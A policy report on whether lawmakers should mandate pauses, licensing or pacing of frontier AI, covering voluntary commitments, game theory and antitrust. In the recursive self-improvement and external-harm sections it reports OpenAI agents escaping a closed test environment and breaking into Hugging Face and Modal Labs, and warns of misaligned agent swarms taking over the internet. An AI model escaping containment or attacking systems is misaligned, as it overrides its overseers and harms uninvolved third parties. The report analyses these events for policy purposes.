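# Should Lawmakers Impose Mandatory Rules on AI Development if the Industry Will Not Agree to a Pause?

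## What a pause is and what lawmakers are being asked to do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and usually one of the most expensive to train. A few companies build them, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some of the companies' leaders have debated whether these developers should slow down or stop for a while, and whether governments should force them to if they will not agree among themselves. By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed measures ranging from audits to a permanent ban on the most advanced systems.

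### The 2023 letter

The debate in its current form began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a March 22 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. More than 30,000 people signed it within six months, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

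The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key actors. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors were to check compliance. If the laboratories could not put a pause in place quickly, the signatories said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

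This request was narrower than the word "pause" may suggest. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not cover AI research in general or the use of products already on the market, and that only a very small pool of developers could train the systems it did cover. The FAQs also conceded that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". They suggested measuring training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), so that a pause could apply to every training run above a threshold. As a precedent, they cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA worked out rules for resuming them safely.

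The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Six months after the pause letter, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed it, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that no new laws had passed. After a year, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had if anything sped up. By then governments had taken other measures, though none stopped a training run. President Biden had directed developers to share safety test results with the US government, 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act.

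Companies kept training large models in the meantime. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, including 14 with estimates higher than GPT-4's, though many of the figures are rough. The highest estimate was for Grok-3, at about 22 times GPT-4's compute. Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed Grok-3, had signed the letter.

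### How developers make a frontier model, and where a law can act

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it responds to an input. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text and other data through the model on a large cluster of chips. The model predicts what comes next, a program measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this step a vast number of times. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the result as "grown more than designed". He calls large training runs experiments and says their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. A regulator therefore cannot determine a model's abilities from the plans for it, so a rule that applies before training has to use a stand-in for ability,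 such as compute.

After pretraining, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Pachocki describes a common method in which a grader, usually another AI, scores the model's actions against a written set of principles, and training rewards high scores. He considers this very effective in the average case but brittle in situations unlike those covered in training.

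Developers test a model after training, as well as during it. Staff, and sometimes outside assessors, look for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons. The company may then release the model, either by running it on its own servers, where it can restrict or withdraw it, or by publishing it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Between training and release, there is often a period when only the company's own staff use the model.

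A law can take hold at several points in this process:

- *Before training.* The government can require developers to register large concentrations of computing power, which the Future of Life Institute recommended in 2023, or to obtain permission before a large run begins.
- *During training.* The government can require reports, or place embedded evaluators in the company, meaning outside assessors who work there with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares them with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They would look at the training process as well as the finished model.
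- *Between training and release.* The government can make tests compulsory and block a model that fails. Amodei proposed mandatory testing of this kind in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A milder arrangement already exists in an executive order of President Trump's. As the former UNESCO official Gabriela Ramos describes it, the order calls on frontier companies to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners.
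- *After release.* The government can order a company to withdraw a system, or make it pay for harm the system causes. With an open-weight model, a withdrawal does not reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Six terms and one imagined developer

A pause is a temporary halt to training or improving models above some threshold. Companies can agree to one together, or a single company can adopt one alone. A moratorium is a pause that a government imposes by law, with penalties for companies that continue.

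Pacing means improving capabilities more slowly without halting training. In Amodei's version, companies take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm they have done so.

Licensing requires a developer to get government permission before training or releasing a covered model. A government suspension order requires one developer to slow, withdraw or shut down a particular system. One bill before Congress, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* A ban prohibits a type of system indefinitely. Bans usually target superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking, although the bills define the word differently.

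Suppose a company has one model on sale and a second, finished model in testing, which it hopes to release next month. It also plans to start pretraining a third, larger model on the first of the month. Both newer models exceed the rule's threshold, wherever that is set, and neither is a superintelligence.

| Rule | Model on sale | Finished model in testing | Larger model about to enter training |
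|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Sales continue | The company may release it as it stands but does not train it further | Training does not begin; the company can change its mind without breaking the law |
| Moratorium | Sales continue | As under a pause | Training would be an offence until the moratorium ends |
| Pacing | Sales continue | Release waits until the safety work and outside checks are complete | Training goes ahead, perhaps later or in smaller steps |
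| Licensing | Sales continue, unless the law also reaches existing models | Release waits for a permit | Training waits for a permit, if the law covers training |
| Suspension order | Sales stop if the order names this model | Work stops if the order names this model | Training stops if the order names this model |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sales continue | Release goes ahead | Training goes ahead, unless the regulator expects the result to cross the line |

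The rules also differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under a licensing rule, the company cannot release a finished model without a permit, so it has to make the case for release. Under a suspension power, the company can release the model unless the regulator orders it not to, so the government has to make the case for stopping it.

Proposals for a pause also differ in their terms. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. The 2023 letter called for a pause that would start immediately and last at least six months, but it named no adjudicator. An October 2025 statement on superintelligence, whose signatories included five Nobel laureates, called instead for a prohibition with no set end date. According to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research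 nonprofit, the prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

People often use these words loosely in public debate. Ramos writes of "Amodei's pause", for instance, although Amodei has called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in an essay reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It can also be hard to tell a halt from a slowdown in practice. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which halts that training run but slows the company as a whole.

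### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The term can refer to partial or full automation of that research. Anthropic reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, and wrote in June 2026 that AI had not reached this point and might never reach it. When Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry, he meant the partial form, in which AI does a growing share of the work under human direction.

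The partial form is well under way. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In one experiment, the company gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the measured performance gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' work for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, able to set its own research questions, by March 2028.

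Whether this becomes a runaway process depends on the work that people still do. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). If AI does four fifths of the work ten times faster than people did, the project runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not push that figure above five, because people still do the last fifth at the old speed. If AI takes over that fifth as well, the ceiling disappears and the supply of computing power becomes the main limit. At Anthropic, the remaining human work is largely choosing goals and judging results, and reviewing Claude's code has become a bottleneck.

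This development has changed what people want a law to do. The 2023 signatories had focused on training, but by that September the Future of Life Institute was recommending licences for deployment. A check at release works well against misuse by outsiders, who cannot use the model before then. It does much less about a model that does AI research, because such a model can have its main effect inside the company without ever being released. The company imagined above could set its finished model to work on the larger one while the release tests were still running, and a rule that covered only release would not prevent this. Testing can also be dangerous. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

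Several recent proposals therefore apply to development itself. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. According to The Decoder, their statement does not call for a pause, and they are particularly concerned about the automation of AI research. Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. WPXI reported that Amodei rejects a pause but has called for blocking both the training and the deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

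### The decisions a lawmaker faces

A lawmaker who takes up any of these proposals has several decisions to make, and the answer to each one narrows the next.

1. Has voluntary restraint failed? Part of the answer lies in whether companies that say they want to slow down are able to do so alone.
2. Is the danger great enough to justify compulsion, given what a delay would cost?
3. Which developers and which systems should the law cover?
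4. Which instrument should it use? The milder ones are disclosure, audits and licences. The stronger ones are suspension orders, speed limits, pauses and bans.
5. Would the law survive in court, and could it get the votes?
6. Could the authorities detect a breach and do something about it?
7. What would China and other countries do in response?

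## Judging whether voluntary restraint has failed

Between June and November 2026, the US government and the leading AI companies adopted four voluntary measures. President Trump signed an executive order on testing models before release, company heads promised to admit outside evaluators, six executives signed an accord at the White House, and Anthropic postponed a training run. None is the kind of pause the 2023 letter called for, but they matter to lawmakers because the case for mandatory rules is weaker if companies already do what a law would require.

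### Five tests for a commitment

A company can promise a good deal without changing its plans. Five questions help to show how far a commitment restrains it:

1. *Does it limit development or only describe it?* A company that promises to publish its test results can still train any model it likes.
2. *Does it cover every leading developer?* A developer that stays out can carry on at full speed.
3. *Can outsiders verify it?* Someone with no stake in the company has to be able to see whether it kept its word.
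4. *Does a breach cost anything?* The cost could be a fine, a lost contract or public embarrassment.
5. *Can the company withdraw alone?* If it can, the commitment lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

AI companies can change their voluntary safety commitments on their own. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time its models reached the level below, ASL-3. It released its first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that by then the policy gave capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had revised the system in October 2024. Whether this was a breach or a revision, Anthropic made the decision alone. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its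 own* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts that in 2025 OpenAI wrote into its rules that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government early access to these models for up to 30 days. The draft had set 90 days, which industry representatives argued would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

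The order does not limit development. If officials learn that a model is dangerous, the framework gives them no power to hold it back, and a separate clause bars interpreting the order as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. The 30 days precede a model's release, so a company can still use the model in its own research before and during the review. The assessment concerns cyber capabilities, so a model that poses a serious biological risk could fall outside it.

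The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the government's voluntary review of AI models would have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The government set up the review in early August, but its parameters were still unclear in mid-September, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). Participating companies let government experts examine their models, which is a real check, but the public cannot see the results of a classified assessment.

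The order contains no penalty for a developer that stays out or leaves, but companies may face more pressure than this suggests. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so a developer that declines to cooperate cannot assume the government will leave it alone. But that pressure comes from powers outside the order, and the order does not indicate when officials would use them.

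### The September essay and the industry's replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believed an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety work. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

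In the essay, Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, admitting outside evaluators. They would come from organisations such as the testing group METR, check whether the company followed its safety practices, and report incidents. The other two steps needed the agreement of rivals or governments, so he did not commit the company to any particular speed of development.

Industry leaders replied quickly, but only Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's specific commitment. He agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. Business Standard's *From AI race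 to AI brakes* reported that Hassabis had already proposed an industry standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown, while Musk favoured having rivals review one another's models before release.

This apparent consensus did not include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the industry its chips. Zuckerberg was not among the leaders whose endorsements Berkowitz listed. Huang had not responded two days later, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The week before, he had suggested that AI laboratories were stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products.

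David Sacks, a former Trump official, drew a different lesson from the essay. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know they were after favourable regulation or an election-season effect. Altman partly agreed. He welcomed federal rules but said OpenAI did not need legislation, or an exemption from competition law, to begin. The company had paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks before a limited release, and its largest planned run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September. Yet by Rodriguez's account, the people testing Astra told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The company had paused without committing to a result it would need before resuming.

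How much evaluators can verify depends on their access. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the laboratories with letting evaluators in but says they have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators with bank supervisors, who have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can report a broken promise, which may damage the company's reputation, but cannot make the company stop.

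### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. They committed their companies to four layers of control, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
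- *An internal oversight team.* Staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- *An external auditor or evaluator.* An independent organisation makes its own assessment of the controls.
- *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from both groups and see that the company deals with what they find.

Unlike the September replies, the accord included Meta and Nvidia. It also committed all its signatories to outside assessment, which only Anthropic and OpenAI had promised before. But coverage is still incomplete. Microsoft develops its own models, yet Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended without signing. Two weeks earlier, Nadella had backed independent auditors and called for mechanisms to make the September proposals "more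 than just talk".

The signatories also did not agree to slow development. A company could install all four layers and still train its next model on the original date. The requirement to fix problems comes closest to a limit, since a serious problem might take months to fix, but each company decides what counts as fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both report a clean audit after very different examinations. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company that broke it or left would risk little beyond its reputation.

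### Anthropic's delay

In November, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from that month to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable, a wait that La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes as experimental. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the changes as first steps towards the legislation he wanted Congress to pass.

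This commitment does limit development, but only partly and only at one company. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports a note in which Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The 14-day rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic itself decides which projects qualify.

Outsiders can check very little about Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. But the same piece contains the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in an October 26 filing that it had put off a pretraining run for more than a month. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so Anthropic has a reason to be truthful about the delay.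 The filing does not oblige the company to keep to the January date or observe the 14 days, however. Amodei has said the delay will last longer if the security work is not good enough by January, and Anthropic will also judge whether the work is good enough.

| Measure | Limits development? | Covers every leading developer? | Can outsiders verify it? | Does breach cost anything? | Can a company withdraw alone? |
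|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No; each developer chooses whether to join | Partly; officials can test the models they receive | No penalty in the order | Yes |
| September essay and replies | No; evaluators observe | No; only Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators | Partly; the company controls access | Reputation | Yes |
| White House Accord | No; it requires controls and audits | No; five developers and Nvidia signed | Partly; there is no common auditor or method | Reputation | Yes |
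| Anthropic's November steps | Yes, in part | No; one company | Barely | Reputation, and legal risk for false statements to investors | Yes |

### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). That is about one day gained for every 14 to 21 days of delay.

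The estimate comes from the group's model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up its own development. The forecasters compare when AI reaches a given milestone with and without a restriction. They report the median because the possible outcomes vary widely. The result depends heavily on the assumption that research continues while pretraining is paused. Researchers can keep looking for better methods and use them in the later run, which makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

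The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model, provided that companies keep it up throughout takeoff, because it recurs with each new system. Suppose the developer imagined earlier has just finished its second model. For 14 days its researchers have to keep using the model already on sale, which is only slightly worse. They lose that small improvement for two weeks, then lose a similar amount when the next model is ready. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the group's model, with superintelligence as the milestone. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a much stronger measure, a 15% cap on the computing power that goes to capabilities research.

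| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed six weeks, research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
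| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Runaway AI-driven progress | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

These figures are forecasts from one model, built by a group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. The group also welcomed the 14-day wait as a useful experiment, so it doesn't dismiss everything Anthropic does. More importantly, the forecasts cover only when capabilities will arrive. Anthropic delayed the run to protect its AI model from theft and to improve alignment, and six weeks of that work could be valuable even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

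Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a company that releases a model late may lose customers while barely changing the date at which AI becomes dangerous. But the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is an order of magnitude longer, and nothing Anthropic has adopted comes close to it.

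### The case for the voluntary route

Voluntary measures can start at once. Altman promised to admit evaluators within hours of Amodei's essay, and the executives signed the accord 17 days after the essay. By the end of November, Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators, while Congress was still considering bills. Companies have also stopped releases when their own staff raised concerns. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers objected, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

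Voluntary commitments are also easy to revise. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that mature knowledge of AI risk could take decades to develop and that detailed regulation might meanwhile settle on the wrong rules. He compared early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He thought critics should focus less on how rigorous a commitment is at the start and more on how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions. But a company can use the same freedom to weaken a commitment, as Anthropic's critics accused it of doing in 2025. Karnofsky's argument is much stronger where companies publish each change prominently and give their reasons. Anthropic showed the dropped promise in a marked-up document linked from the policy's history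 page, but did not mention it on the page itself.

Evaluators have already produced information that lawmakers can use. Between August 12 and October 29, METR studied Anthropic from the inside, which no law required Anthropic to allow. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier rate (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. He quotes METR as saying that redactions removed some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Under a voluntary arrangement like this, an evaluator can learn a great deal and still be unable to share the most important findings with lawmakers.

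A voluntary practice may also become law. The accord's signatories wrote that codifying the four layers "may make sense" over time, and Zuckerberg called the agreement a starting point for industry standards. Amodei thinks competition for recruits can spread good practices before then. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says rivals then take an interest in those practices. OpenAI's quick promise on evaluators fits this theory, but one case cannot show how widely it applies. Amodei does not treat this process as a substitute for legislation, and has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

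### Refusing a pause and agreeing to something weaker

Amodei has explicitly rejected a pause, but it is less accurate to say that the industry broke a promise to pause. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed a plan under which training continues, and the accord contains no promise to stop. Anthropic pledged in June to slow down only if every rival did the same, according to Tech Trenches, and no joint halt has followed. On November 30 Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but they gave no threshold at which it would stop.

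A lawmaker who wants a moratorium cannot point to a broken promise and has to show that the danger justifies more than the companies ever offered. If audits and outside evaluators would be enough, lawmakers can judge the companies by their own undertakings, by checking whether each signatory has appointed an external auditor and an independent board committee, and whether evaluators may publish what they find.

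By December 2026, voluntary restraint had failed to limit AI development across the industry. Each halt applied to a single company and usually lasted only weeks, and the company could end it whenever it chose. Outside scrutiny has made more progress and is too new to call a failure, but the redactions in METR's report are an early sign that companies will keep control over what such scrutiny reveals.

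## Why companies that want to slow down may be unable to do so alone

AI company employees asked the US government for help in July 2026 because, they wrote, "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If they are right, a law could help companies that already want to slow down. Another argument for mandatory rules applies whether or not companies want them. AI can harm people who never bought it, and a company has too little reason to take their losses into account.

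### The race as a game

Suppose two equally strong companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. Each number measures how good an outcome is for a company, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better by one point in either case, so A does not have to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both companies race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down does not solve it, because each company still gains a point by breaking the promise.

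A penalty for racing can solve this problem. If the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) is more than 1, a company that races gets less than 3 against a slow rival and less than 1 against a racing one, so slowing is the better choice in both cases. Both companies then slow down and get 3, and neither pays a fine. A chief executive can therefore sincerely ask for a law that restricts his own company. Amodei has called regulation the most effective method of pacing because it reaches companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes the passage to attack it.

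Real companies play this game more than once, which gives them a way to cooperate without a law. Each can threaten to race forever if the other races once. A company that races first then gets 4 in the first round and 2 in every later round, instead of a steady 3. With these numbers, it will keep cooperating if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But the threat depends on rivals noticing, and if that takes them two rounds, the required figure rises from 50% to about 71%. The threat also fails if a short period of racing could produce a permanent lead, which is what some people expect from recursive self-improvement.

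Anthropic's June offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same does not quite fit the prisoner's dilemma. A company with the payoffs in the table would race as soon as its rival slowed. If Anthropic means what it wrote, it would rather slow down together than race alone. Suppose both companies have this preference, so that the lone racer gets 2.5 instead of 4. Each company then does best by matching what the other does. Good inspection might be enough to get both to slow down, since neither wants to race if it can trust the other to slow. A lawmaker can't easily tell which game the companies are in, because a company that planned to cheat would make the same offer, but an adequate penalty for racing would make slowing the better choice in either game.

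The model gives companies only two choices, so it makes them look more helpless than they are. Anthropic and OpenAI have each halted training for weeks on their own. A longer halt is much harder because customers and investors have more time to leave. Investors have a lot of money at stake, and Axios ties roughly 40% of the stock market to their expectations of AI.

### Three ways the argument can fail

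The first problem is a company that does not believe in the danger. Suppose it values racing alone at 5, racing together at 4 and slowing together at 3. A law that makes both companies slow down leaves this one worse off than if both had raced. If its rival slows, the company gains 2 by racing, so the expected penalty has to exceed 2 to deter it. Meta is a real example, since Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown in September, according to the business site Under30CEO. Lawmakers cannot tell Meta that a pause would give it what it secretly wants, so they have to justify the rule by the harm it prevents to others.

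A different problem arises if the law covers A and B but a third company outside the law races. That company could be a small American developer below the law's threshold or a foreign one outside its jurisdiction. A and B may then each get about 1, the payoff for slowing while a rival races, when they could have had 2 without the law. They would still slow down, because the penalty makes racing worth less than 1 to them. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

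Finally, the authorities may detect too few breaches. If they catch half of them, a fine above 2 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the fine must exceed 10, which is two and a half times the best result a company can get in the original game. Lawmakers can set fines at any level, but they cannot collect more than a company has.

### Harm to people who are not customers

The game counts only the companies' gains and losses. It leaves out bystanders such as Hugging Face, which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked during the July test, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. Axios reports that the agents also got into a second company, Modal Labs. Neither had agreed to take part in the test. OpenAI stood to gain from research whose risk fell partly on others.

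Economists call the part of an accident's cost that falls on others an external harm. A company that doesn't pay that part will spend too little on preventing accidents, and this would be true of OpenAI even if it had no rivals. External harm is therefore a stronger reason for a law than the race between companies, and it applies to companies that dismiss the danger as well as those that fear it.

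A court can in principle correct the problem by making the company pay for all the damage, but limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, limits how much the court can collect. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that later damage could be worse. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, puts Anthropic's value at its share sale at about $1.5 trillion. At that value, Anthropic could in theory pay for the disaster Amodei describes, but not for one several times larger.

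Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of causing $6 trillion in damage, and a $30 billion precaution would remove the risk. The expected damage is $60 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. But shareholders' losses are capped at $1.5 trillion, so their expected loss is $15 billion and they save money by skipping the precaution.

In practice, a company can pay for less harm than its market value suggests, because that value mostly reflects the profits investors expect, and much of it would disappear after a disaster. A smaller developer reaches its limit sooner. If it is worth $10 billion, its shareholders lose the same amount whether it causes $10 billion or $10 trillion of damage. Executives have other reasons to be careful, including the risk of prison and having to live through the disaster themselves, but those reasons do not grow in proportion to the harm.

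### Why competitors cannot simply agree

Companies that want to escape the race could try signing a contract to pause together, but the contract might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, which means that they do not consider the justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and a joint pause could look very much like one.

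Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a danger test, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they have dealt with the problem.

- *Each company decides for itself whether to pause.* This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
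- *Each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which triggers the pauses.* This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- *The companies commit to one another to pause.* This carries the most risk, because a court could treat it as an illegal limit on output.

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating help make a pause work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists. Holland & Knight see similar problems in agreements to limit training compute, training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. They see much less risk if companies fund safety research together and each sets its own timetable. A company can also host embedded evaluators without any agreement with its competitors. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a joint promise to slow down, but it gives companies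 little excuse for neglecting safety.

Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. Still, a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation and treble damages (three times the plaintiffs' losses). State attorneys general could also sue, even if federal authorities chose not to.

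In a September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products.

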